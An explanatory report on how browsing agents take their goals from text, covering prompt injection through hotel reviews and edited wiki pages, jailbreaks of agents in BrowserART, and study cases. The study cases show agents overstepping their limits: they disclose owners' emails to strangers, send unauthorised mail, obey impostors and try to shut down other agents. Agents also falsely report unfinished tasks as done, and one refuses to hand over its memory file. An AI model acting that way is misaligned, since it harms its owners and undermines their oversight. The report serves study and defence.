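# How prompts change the goals of deployed web-browsing agents

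## How a browsing agent works and where its goal comes from

A browsing agent is an AI system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and submits forms until it judges the task finished. A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, chooses each action. Several large companies now offer browsing agents. Google began adding one, called auto browse, to its Chrome browser in January 2026. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, testers used it to schedule appointments, file expense reports and get quotes from plumbers.

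Unlike a chatbot that only looks things up, an agent also acts. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes an OpenAI extension for Chrome that has a mode for each. In Chat mode, ChatGPT reads the user's open tabs and answers questions about them. In Work mode, it can click, type and submit inside those tabs, often on sites where the user has already signed in.

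### The loop

Every browsing agent runs some version of the same cycle, which Google describes for developers building agents on its Gemini models. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the browser. The model replies with one proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and a brief reason for it. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model interacts with the browser only indirectly, receiving information about the page in these messages and returning a few lines of structured text for other software to execute.

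Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the cycle down formally. Call the user's task *x*, the observation at step *t* *o<sub>t</sub>*, and the action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The agent A chooses each action from the whole history so far:

*a<sub>t</sub>* = A(*h<sub>t</sub>*), where *h<sub>t</sub>* = {*x*, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*}

The user's task appears once in this history, followed by a growing list of observations and actions. By the twentieth step, the user has written only one of the forty entries.

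Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel in Porto for the night of 14 March, for no more than €120 in total. The table shows one way the task could run. It omits the developer's standing instructions and the user's request because they accompany every step.

| Step | Page in front of the model | Record of earlier steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty tab | Nothing yet | Open a booking site |
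| 2 | A search form with a calendar | Site opened | Enter Porto and the dates, then search |
| 3 | A list of hotels with prices, ratings and advertisements | Search done for 14 March | Open a hotel at €104 |
| 4 | The hotel's description, room types and guest reviews | One candidate at €104 | Select a room |
| 5 | A checkout page, total €109 with city tax | Room selected | Ask the user to approve the payment |
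| 6 | A confirmation page | Payment approved and made | Report the booking and stop |

### What the model has in front of it

The material a model receives for a single decision is its context. For a browsing agent this has four main parts.

The developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, come first. They describe the agent's job, the form of its input and the actions it can take. The website Glama hosts a copy of the instructions from an earlier version of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent. According to these instructions, the model receives the current address, the open tabs, a list of clickable elements, a screenshot and a history of its steps. The instructions also describe the user's request as the ultimate objective, which "has the highest priority".

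The user's request comes next, and the agent may combine it with other information. Auto browse also draws on the user's preferences, earlier instructions and previously shared details, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. A remembered dislike of noisy streets could therefore affect which Porto hotel the agent picks, even if the user didn't mention it this time.

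The page takes up much of the remaining space, and developers have to decide how to show it to the model. Raw HTML, the code behind a web page, is too bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a single form box that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a compact description of headings, buttons and text boxes intended for screen readers. The same box takes only a few lines in the tree. Each element has a reference number, so the model can answer with "type this into element 39". The tree can be incomplete, because many sites leave buttons without labels.

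The alternative is a screenshot, which preserves the layout but requires the model to click in the right place. This is hard on hotel calendars, where each date may occupy a cell only 24 pixels wide, and Vardanyan found that models often clicked the wrong one. Some developers print numbers over the clickable elements in the screenshot. That works on a sparse page, but on a crowded calendar the labels overlap.

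Vardanyan runs a company whose agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots, and so has a stake in the comparison. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, supports the same conclusion. It tested the same models on copies of familiar websites, including a hotel-booking site. On the unmodified sites, agents that received only screenshots completed between 21 and 51 percentage points fewer tasks than agents that received the page as text. The two groups also ran on different software, which may explain part of the gap. *ComponentBench* (2026) controls for this by comparing three versions of an agent that share the same software and differ only in what they see and how they refer to a target on the page.

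Whichever form the developer chooses, the model receives the page as a single input that mixes content from several authors. On the page at step 4 of the Porto task, the hotel wrote the description, strangers wrote the reviews and the booking site created the buttons.

The last part is the record of earlier steps, some of which the model writes. In the set-up that *Back to Basics* (2026) describes, the model produces a short memory along with each action and reads its memory of previous steps at the next turn. If the model mistakenly notes at step 3 that €104 is the full price, it may treat that note as fact at step 5.

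Long tasks also produce more text than the model's context can hold. Yin and colleagues capped the text at 26,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Beyond that limit, their software replaced the oldest turns with a short summary of facts and kept the standing instructions and the latest page. Commercial products use similar inputs, but their makers publish less about how they arrange them. OpenAI says the context for Codex, its coding agent, which can also work in Chrome, can include page text, screenshots, tool calls, summaries and messages.

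### Where the goal is

A conventional booking program would store the price limit in a variable and compare every price with it, and nothing written in a hotel's description could change that number. A browsing agent usually has no such variable. The €120 limit exists as words in the request, and the model has to work out at every step what those words require. The request makes clear whether the limit covers city tax, but not whether a bed in a hostel dormitory counts as a hotel, so the model has to decide.

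Restrictions on the agent's conduct often work the same way. Rijo reproduces a sample request from OpenAI for ChatGPT to fill out a registration form and "stop before submitting". Unless another part of the product also blocks the submission, that restriction holds only if the model follows it.

Little separates the goal from the rest of the agent's context. In the text format that Yin and colleagues used, the goal is on the first line, followed by the last action, any error, the page's address and the page's elements. A developer can label each part and declare that the user's request outranks the others, as the old Browser Use instructions do. But the labels and the declaration are also text, which the model has to interpret along with the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data. Both users,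 who write the request, and outsiders, who write on pages the agent will read, therefore have a way to change the goal.

The text in the context only partly explains an agent's goal, because the model also has habits from its training. *WebGym* (2026) shows how one such habit forms. Its training method lets a model attempt many web tasks and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. For actions from successful attempts, the method then increases π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *o*<sub>≤*t*</sub>, *T*), the probability of an action given the task *T* and everything observed so far. This training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, a small model, from 26.2% to 42.9% on a set of tasks unlike those it had practised on. The reward does not depend on who wrote the text in an observation, and a model trained this way would probably lean towards finishing whatever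 it takes the task to be.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically do this by rewarding the model for responses that human or AI raters prefer. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) defines harmful requests to include those that are malicious, dangerous, illegal or unethical, or that break the provider's terms of use. The trained model should book a hotel room when asked but refuse to book fifty rooms with stolen card details, even though its standing instructions put the user first.

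The model also has to infer when it has reached the goal. Yin and colleagues altered their test websites in ways that a competent person could work around. Some sites, for instance, showed a change as saved when the server had stored nothing. Six of the agents tested received the page as text, and in 75% of their failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. At step 6, such an agent would report a booking that does not exist.

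### Model, framework and product

People use the word "agent" for three different things, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others.

The model is the trained network that chooses the next action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a current example. The model cannot open a page or press a button on its own.

The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies the browser, tools, memory and loop. One example is Browser Use, whose current version, *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026), was released on 22 November. Anyone may download and modify it, and it works with GPT-6 Luna, models from Anthropic or Google, or a model running on the user's own computer. Since version 1.0, the model has worked by writing short pieces of Python code, which the framework runs against the browser before returning the output. This allows more flexible actions within the same loop.

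A deployed product combines a model, a framework and the provider's own protections, and the provider runs it as a service. One example is Google's auto browse, which acts on the user's computer while the model runs on Google's servers, as 9to5Google reported in *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). The user reviews a plan before the agent starts. Google says auto browse aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form, and that it may hand control back to the user for the last step of a financial transaction, so in the Porto task the user might well press the final button.

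Other products work differently. According to Anthropic, the side panel of Claude in Chrome starts in a mode where Claude works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses only when something needs approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine. At launch it could not sign in to websites or make payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI has since removed the sign-in limit. OpenAI also launched Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT, in October 2025 and was withdrawing it by July 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. Some of its agent features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). A 2025 test of Atlas therefore describes a product nobody can now use, although it may still be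 informative about the underlying model.

### Safeguards and how testers score attacks

A safeguard is a protection outside the model, such as a filter on incoming pages or a check on outgoing actions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between defences that developers train into a model and separate modules that intercept harmful material before the model reads it. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, when ChatGPT's cloud browser is asked to sign in, a second model checks the request and the site that would receive the password for signs of deception. If somebody connects a product's model to a different framework, the model keeps its refusal training but loses the product's safeguards.

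To measure how well either kind of protection holds, researchers attack the agent and report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack achieves its aim. Both the aim and the unit of counting vary between studies. Kumar and colleagues count how many harmful behaviours from a fixed list of 100 an agent attempts. Wang and colleagues count the runs in which the agent carries out what an outsider wanted, and they record separately whether the user's own task suffered. If an agent booked the right hotel but also sent the user's address to a stranger, the run would count as a successful attack even though the user's task was complete. Any comparison of percentages from these two studies therefore needs a note of what each one counts.

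## Who is entitled to change an agent's goal

Text can change a browsing agent's goal in three ways, and people often call all of them prompt injection. In redirection, the user gives the agent a new goal that the provider permits. In misuse, the user gives it a harmful or forbidden goal. In hijacking, an outsider gives it a goal by placing instructions in content that the agent reads while working for the user.

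| Event | Who supplies the new goal | May that person set it? | Example from the Porto task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | The user | Yes | "Make it Braga instead" |
| Misuse | The user | No, because the provider forbids this goal | Book fifty rooms with stolen card details |
| Hijacking | An outsider | No, whatever the goal | Text in a guest review leads the agent to book a different hotel |

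A good agent follows the first change and resists the other two, misuse and hijacking, for different reasons. In misuse, the user wants something the provider doesn't allow. In hijacking, the user is usually a victim, and the outsider's goal may be one the provider would allow. Booking a different hotel for €115 is legal and within the user's budget, so a model that checks only for harmful requests would not refuse it.

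### The formal version

Wang and colleagues define attacks by what they alter. An agent works on the user's task *x* in an environment ℰ, which for a browsing agent is the web, and produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of observations and actions:

τ = {*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>T</sub>*, *a<sub>T</sub>*}

Direct prompt injection changes the user's input from *x* to *x*′, while indirect prompt injection leaves *x* alone and changes the environment from ℰ to ℰ′. Either change can produce a different trajectory, τ′. Wang and colleagues score the attacker's aim and the user's task separately, and also check whether τ′ is a coherent run. An agent that opens the same hotel calendar forty times fails that check and achieves neither the attacker's aim nor the user's task.

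This notation records where the text entered but not who wrote it. A user changes *x* to *x*′ by switching from Porto to Braga, by asking for fifty rooms on stolen cards, or by unknowingly pasting a stranger's instructions into the request, although the last case is closer to hijacking than to misuse.

The gap matters little for Wang and colleagues' purpose. Their test set, StakeBench, simulates online shopping, and its main attacks come from outsiders who can change only reviews, ratings and sellers' product information, not the agent's software, its standing instructions or the state of the browser. StakeBench includes direct injection as a reference condition, which deliberately gives the attacker more access than a real reviewer or seller would have. It measures deviation from the user's task only for indirect injection, where an unaltered *x* remains available for comparison.

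To tell redirection, misuse and hijacking apart, an agent needs two further facts: who wrote the text, and what that person may ask for.

### The order of authority

OpenAI publishes its rules on who may change an agent's goal in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition assigns every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at lower levels (OpenAI, 2025).

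| Level | Source | What it might contain in the Porto task |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Do not help with card fraud |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary these rules by product or by type of user | Extra restrictions for a teenager |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Ask before every payment |
| User | The person using it | Book a hotel for no more than €120 |
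| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override | Report the booking without swearing |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages | Hotel descriptions, reviews, screenshots and notes from earlier steps |

OpenAI reserves the system level of authority for itself, so the system prompt that another company writes for its booking agent has only developer authority, despite its name. Someone who runs an open-source framework at home may be both developer and user.

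The model is meant to first collect the instructions in the Model Spec and in the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-authority instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It should not collect instructions from a web page unless someone with authority has delegated some of it to the page.

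Under this procedure, "Make it Braga instead" overrides the earlier instruction in the Porto task because it comes later at the same level of authority. A root rule forbids the request to use stolen cards. The instruction in the guest review has no authority, however harmless it looks. OpenAI illustrates the difference between forbidden and permitted requests with a user who wants help making a bomb and one who wants the model to mock them. A hard safety boundary rules out the first request, while the second generally overrides a default against abuse.

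The model's own notes also rank lowest in authority. If the model writes at step 3 that the user would probably pay more for a better room, the €120 limit still applies.

All of this depends on labels that the model does not control. The application records whether a message came from the developer, the user or a tool. If a framework puts a web page into the same message as the user's request, only quotation marks or a similar marker can show the model where the user's words end.

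OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found this order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

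OpenAI's new list of risks separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers, which is close to the distinction between hijacking and misuse. The 2025 edition put a model misled by a malicious website in the same category as one that misunderstands a request to tidy the desktop and deletes every file. OpenAI also moved its rule on limiting side effects from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference.

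The order describes intended behaviour. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only practical use can show how well they follow it.

### Hard cases

Pasted text is a hard case because it reaches the model in the user's own message. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for help writing an email that summarises it for colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to send private data from the user's mailbox to a stranger. The user has not put the article in quotation marks, so on a literal reading all of it has user authority. OpenAI still wants the model to draft the summary, point out the odd instruction and not follow it unless the user asks again. This follows from a separate rule that a model should check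 before taking an action that could do serious harm if it cannot tell where the instruction came from.

That example is easy because few people would want their private data sent to a stranger. It is harder when the user pastes in a friend's email about Porto that says "take the one by the river and get breakfast". The user may have meant the friend's advice as a request or as background, and no ranking of sources can settle which. If breakfast costs extra, the agent should probably ask.

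A booking site may tell visitors to take a further step, such as confirming an email address before they pay. The site has no authority over the agent, but its instruction also describes how the site works, and the agent cannot book the room without following it. OpenAI allows a model to pursue only the goals that its instructions entail, and confirming an address is part of booking a room. Joining a loyalty scheme is not, if non-members can also book. If the site sells rooms only to members, the user's request could support either joining or declining.

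The order of authority is clearer for steps that would expose the user's personal information. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent is checking whether someone qualifies for a tax credit, and a page recommends a verification service that would receive the person's social security number and income. The agent should ignore the recommendation and look for an official source.

For the cases in between, OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on a scope that sets what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant asks the user to approve a budget of $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. The agent needs new approval for anything outside the agreed scope, even if it would benefit the user. OpenAI acknowledges that a scope can be too narrow, because people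 who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to approving everything. Dots, the always-on agents in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), use a version of this idea in which users give them goals and define what they can do on their own.

Email is harder still. Suppose the user tells an agent to deal with the morning's messages, and one of them is from a colleague asking for a file. The colleague's email is tool output, so it has no authority. The user's instruction does have authority, and by giving it the user may have delegated some authority to the people who write in, but the ranking of authority doesn't specify how much. The ranking also treats the colleague the same as a stranger, which a human assistant wouldn't do. The agent has to work out from context whether this colleague normally receives such files and whether the message really came from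 the colleague.

Even when a user explicitly tells an agent to follow a page's instructions, the authority this gives the page has limits. OpenAI describes a user who tells an agent to follow the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the page to instruct readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask the user, because these instructions contradict what an IT department would normally want.

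Some web pages may include text meant for automated visitors. One hotel might tell agents to use a separate booking form, and another might ask them to leave. Neither notice can give the agent a new goal, but the second concerns the use of the hotel's own site, over which the user has no special right. OpenAI tells its models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when they interpret an instruction, and the 2026 edition adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America. Both are reasons for the agent to leave. If the user then insists, the user's instruction outranks the notice unless carrying on would break a root rule, for instance by violating the law. The ranking of instructions does not determine whether carrying on would be illegal.

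Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples new to the 2026 edition have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The altered wiki page and the pasted article, both from the earlier edition, have the same weakness. An agent could handle both correctly by noticing that the request was dangerous, without working out who was entitled to make it.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

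In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed how agents respond to requests from several people with different authority over them. The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had long-term memory and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command, and dealt with people through email and the chat service Discord. At least one agent had no working browser, but like browsing agents, they all took their goals largely from text.

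The study calls the person who set up and controlled an agent its owner, anyone else who dealt with it a non-owner, and the company that supplied the model the provider. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies, the last of which took place after the two weeks, and five attempts that failed. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that agents misbehave in realistic conditions, and did not estimate how often.

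In one case study, agents did most of what non-owners asked, even when the person asking had no connection with the laboratory and the owner had never mentioned them. The agents ran commands, transferred files and disclosed their contents. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but later disclosed it, along with a bank account number, by passing on the email that contained both.

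The owners may have wanted some of this help. The agents shared chat rooms with members of the laboratory and had instructions to introduce themselves to researchers there, so helping a colleague was not clearly forbidden. OpenAI's order would not remove this uncertainty, which also arose with the colleague's email, because it has only one level for users. If the software labelled everyone in a chat room as a user, a later instruction from anyone there would override the owner's.

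The agents were better at refusing requests that looked harmful. One refused to help forge the sender of an email. Another rejected false claims of special authority in more than 14 variations. A third warned another agent that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a safety policy together. The agents seem to have judged requests mainly by how dangerous they looked, and much less by who was making them. Refusal training encourages agents to consider how dangerous a request looks, but protection against outsiders also requires them to consider who is asking, because a list of emails can look harmless even when the emails belong to someone other than the requester.

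Two cases involving an agent called Ash show how far a non-owner could push an agent while its owner was silent. In the first, Ash disabled its own email software to protect a non-owner's secret. The message remained in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the software. In the second, a researcher complained that Ash had named six people in a public post without their consent. Ash then deleted the names from its memory, revealed some of its internal files, and agreed to leave the server and stop answering other people. It refused to hand over or delete its full memory file. More than an hour after Ash first agreed to leave, the owner told it to stay, and it complied at once.

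The researcher's complaint in the second case was fair, so the case involves more than a failure to recognise an attacker. The researcher had good reason to ask for a correction but no right to decide whether somebody else's agent stayed on the server. An order of authority ranks commands and has no obvious place for someone who is owed something but is not in charge.

Providers can also override an owner's wishes without telling anyone. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when a researcher raised politically sensitive subjects, including the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to the service that the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses to supply the model. OpenAI's order of authority also puts the provider above the user, but users can read most of OpenAI's rules.

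Some of the worst outcomes came after an agent accepted an outsider's document as a lasting source of rules. Ash adopted a "constitution" that a non-owner could still edit. Ash later tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent emails without authorisation. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. As with the altered wiki page, the agent had trusted a source whose contents could later change.

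An agent that ranks people correctly can still obey the wrong person if it mistakes one for another. A researcher posing as Ash's owner persuaded it to delete its memory and configuration files and to reassign administrative access. Ash had detected the same impersonation in a different conversation, where it checked the account's permanent identifier. In the eleventh case study, an impostor got Ash to send a defamatory message to its entire mailing list. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into an agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent that works across many services will often have no stable identifier to check.

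## When the user gives the agent a harmful goal

Checking who sent an instruction does little to prevent misuse, so the model must decline the user's harmful goal or a safeguard must block it. In 2024 tests, many models trained to refuse harmful requests attempted tasks with a browser that they had refused as chatbots.

### Why a refusal in chat may not carry over

Suppose a user wants a message that will trick someone into revealing a social security number. A chatbot either writes the message or declines, and then does nothing more until the user types again. If it writes the message, the user still has to send it.

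An agent's model receives the same request in the middle of other work. Its context also contains an email page, a list of buttons and a record of earlier steps, and it has to choose the next action. Kumar and colleagues point out that many harmful tasks on the web consist of steps that are harmless in themselves, such as opening a blank message. Similarly, a single login attempt may look the same whether the agent is helping someone log in or repeatedly guessing the password to somebody else's account.

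The loop also gives the model more than one chance to comply, because the framework may respond to a refusal by sending the page again and waiting for an action. If a model declines a harmful request with probability *p* at each step, independently of what it did before, it declines at all *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. A model that declines 95% of the time would therefore decline all ten times in a ten-step run in only about 60% of runs (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60).

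In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because the model can usually read its earlier refusals. But an agent can still start carrying out a request it has already refused. Kumar and colleagues asked an agent running on o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to open an account with false personal details. The agent declined three times, started filling in a false name, and then declined twice more.

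Training may explain part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers teach refusal mostly with short requests and include few examples of harmful browser use. A model trained this way could learn to refuse a harmful question without learning to refuse browser actions that would cause the same harm.

### BrowserART

In October 2024, the same researchers released BrowserART, a test suite that compares how models respond to harmful requests in chat and as browser agents. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes its published form, which has 100 harmful tasks, each in two versions. The chat version asks a model for something harmful, such as a plan, and the browser version asks an agent to do the equivalent on a website, such as emailing or posting the plan. The researchers changed the wording as little as they could, but added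 details such as a recipient's address where the agent would otherwise have had to ask for them.

Forty-seven of the tasks involve harmful content, such as a phishing message or disinformation, and the other 53 involve harmful actions on a site, such as clicking repeatedly on an advertisement to commit fraud or creating a false identity. The researchers adapted 54 tasks from HarmBench and AirBench 2024, two existing collections for chatbots, and wrote the other 46.

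For 77 tasks, the agents worked on 40 synthetic websites that imitated services such as Gmail and Twitter, so no real person received their messages. Unlike the originals, these sites had only the functions each task needed. The other 23 tasks started from Google's search page or used sites without real users, and the researchers watched these runs so they could intervene.

All the agents ran on OpenHands, an open-source framework, and read pages through the accessibility tree. The researchers first tested each agent on ten harmless tasks, because an agent that cannot use a website will look safe even if its model would comply with harmful requests. They left out a second framework, SeeAct, because its agents failed this check.

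#### How the researchers scored the runs

For harmful content tasks, GPT-4o read the text that the agent had typed and judged whether it was harmful. For 43 of the 53 interaction tasks, GPT-4o read the list of the agent's actions instead. For the other ten, code on the website detected the relevant events, such as more than three login attempts, without an AI judge. An attempt counted as harmful whether or not it succeeded.

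The researchers checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found that it had marked some harmless runs as harmful and missed some harmful ones. They concluded that these errors did not change the main findings. A difference of two or three tasks between models still means little, especially since GPT-4o was also one of the models tested.

#### What the agents attempted

The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model attempted. The last column counts a task if the agent attempted it when asked directly or under any of the four attacks described below.

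| Model | Chat, asked directly | Agent, asked directly | Agent, request rewritten by a person | Agent, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 74 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 25 | 65 | 74 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 24 | 84 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 22 | 70 | 75 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 13 | 63 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 11 | 40 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 10 | 73 | 75 |

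Every model attempted more of the tasks as an agent than in chat. The increase was largest for the two GPT-4 models and smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A chatbot had to write something harmful to be counted, whereas an agent could be counted for starting a harmful series of clicks. That can't explain GPT-4o's result, though. Its agent attempted 74 tasks, and only 53 tasks in the whole set were interaction tasks, so at least 21 of its attempts involved harmful content, where the judge read what the agent had typed. In chat, GPT-4o produced something harmful for only 12 of the 100 tasks.

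The researchers ran two further checks to see whether long text or access to tools alone could explain the gap. When they put the code of a long Wikipedia page, nearly 25,000 tokens, in front of every chat request, only Gemini complied more often, and only slightly. They also gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, without placing them in a browser, and the models refused about as reliably as they had in chat. Neither long text nor access to tools was enough to produce the gap, although the Wikipedia page was unrelated to the request and did not change from step to step as a browser does.

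#### Jailbreaks designed for chatbots

The researchers next tried four jailbreaks on the tasks each agent had refused: a standard opening that misdescribes the agent's situation, two kinds of machine-generated suffix, and a human rewrite of the request. All four came from earlier work on chatbots.

Rewriting worked best. Agents running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and those running on o1-preview attempted 63. These totals appear to include tasks the agents had already attempted when asked directly. If so, rewriting succeeded on 24 of the 26 tasks that GPT-4o had refused and 50 of the 87 that o1-preview had refused. A low score for direct requests therefore did not reliably predict how an agent would respond to a determined user. Llama 3.1 attempted the fewest tasks when asked directly, but attempted 73 after rewriting.

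Claude 3 Opus resisted best, attempting 41 tasks across all methods. Kumar and colleagues also tried an attack through a feature of Anthropic's developer interface. This attack succeeded on up to 90% of tasks with an agent running on Claude 3 Opus, but they left it out of the main comparison because it changed more than the user's message.

The researchers tested all the models in an open framework. They turned off Gemini's safety filter, for example, so the results show how well refusal training worked without it, not how a finished product would have behaved.

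### Three design features that weaken refusal

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, looked for the cause by starting with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot and adding parts of OpenHands one at a time. They gave each version the same ten harmful requests three times.

The researchers relied mainly on people to grade the runs. They used five levels because they would miss agents that apologise and then carry on if they used a yes-or-no score. In a clear refusal, the model declines and stops at once. In a soft refusal, it declines at some point but still takes at least one action. In the other three levels, the model never declines, and it may produce no harmful plan, produce a workable one, or carry the plan out.

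| Version of GPT-4o | Clear refusals | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 30 |
| With the user's request also in the system prompt | 93.3% | 28 |
| With actions also chosen one step at a time | 73.3% | 22 |
| With page observations and a history of actions as well | 53.3% | 16 |

The complete agent, shown in the last row, went through 46.7% of runs without declining and completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs. Chiang and colleagues use 46.7% as their headline jailbreak rate, but that figure includes runs in which the agent accepted the request without producing a workable harmful plan.

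#### The request in the system prompt

OpenHands copies the user's request into the system prompt, which helps the model keep track of it during a long task. Copying the request there lowered clear refusals from 100% to 93.3%. Chiang and colleagues suggest that refusal training rarely covers harmful requests in the system prompt, because system prompts normally contain general guidance. The copying also blurs the order of authority, since it puts the user's words in a place reserved for the developer's. Under OpenAI's rules, this shouldn't make a forbidden goal acceptable, because developers can't authorise one either.

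The framework may also reword the request before copying it. Chiang and colleagues found that this could soften a harmful request or add details the user had not supplied. When they turned off the rewording in the complete agent, clear refusals rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the agent completed the harmful task in the same share of runs.

#### One action at a time

Having the model choose its actions one at a time lowered clear refusals by a further 20 percentage points, to 73.3%. When it planned every action in advance, it refused more often, in 83.3% of runs. The researchers' explanation is that writing out a full plan can show the model where the plan leads, whereas choosing only the next click may not. Neither method had any effect when the request appeared only in the user's message, so the loss of refusals came from combining the method with the system prompt.

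#### Observations and history

Live pages and a record of earlier actions lowered the rate of clear refusals by another 20 percentage points, to 53.3%. Chiang and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the length of the context, the complexity of web pages and the chance to revise a decision after each new observation. BrowserART's Wikipedia check makes context length alone a less likely explanation, at least for GPT-4o. The record of a task already under way may matter more, because it makes the next step look like a continuation.

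The experiment was too small to give precise percentages. A fall of 20 points is six runs, and because each request ran three times, two requests could account for all of it. The study also used only one model and one framework. It added the features in a fixed order, so it did not measure the effect of observations or history alone. The results give good reason to think that a framework's design can weaken refusal, but only a rough idea of how much each feature contributes.

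#### Imitation websites and real ones

Chiang and colleagues ran most of these tests on BrowserART's imitation websites. Clear refusals fell from 53.3% on the imitation sites to 10% on real ones. They had suspected that a model might recognise an imitation site as artificial and take the request less seriously, which would have made refusals more common on real sites.

However, the agent was much less able to complete the harmful task on real sites. It succeeded in one run in 30 (3.3%), compared with 33.3% on the imitations. Real pages are more complicated, and the 2024 model often got lost in them. Newer models are better at using websites, so they are less likely to fail at a harmful task because the page is complicated.

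### Refusal rates in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. The large developers test how their models handle harmful agent tasks before releasing them, and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test of 112 malicious computer tasks. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The model works in an isolated environment with tools for operating a graphical screen and a command line.

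Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, compared with 81.70% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The number of tasks the model failed to refuse fell from about 20 to seven. The improvement came mainly in tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Three other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, refused between 84% and 86%.

Anthropic found no similar progress in a separate test of its coding agent. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and Opus 4.8 refused 89.42%. The test also included sensitive but permitted requests, which a model with a high refusal rate may also refuse. Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate for malicious requests, 92.37%, but helped with only 91.55% of the permitted ones, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for legitimate computer tasks,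 so the 93.75% does not show whether Opus 5 also refused more of those.

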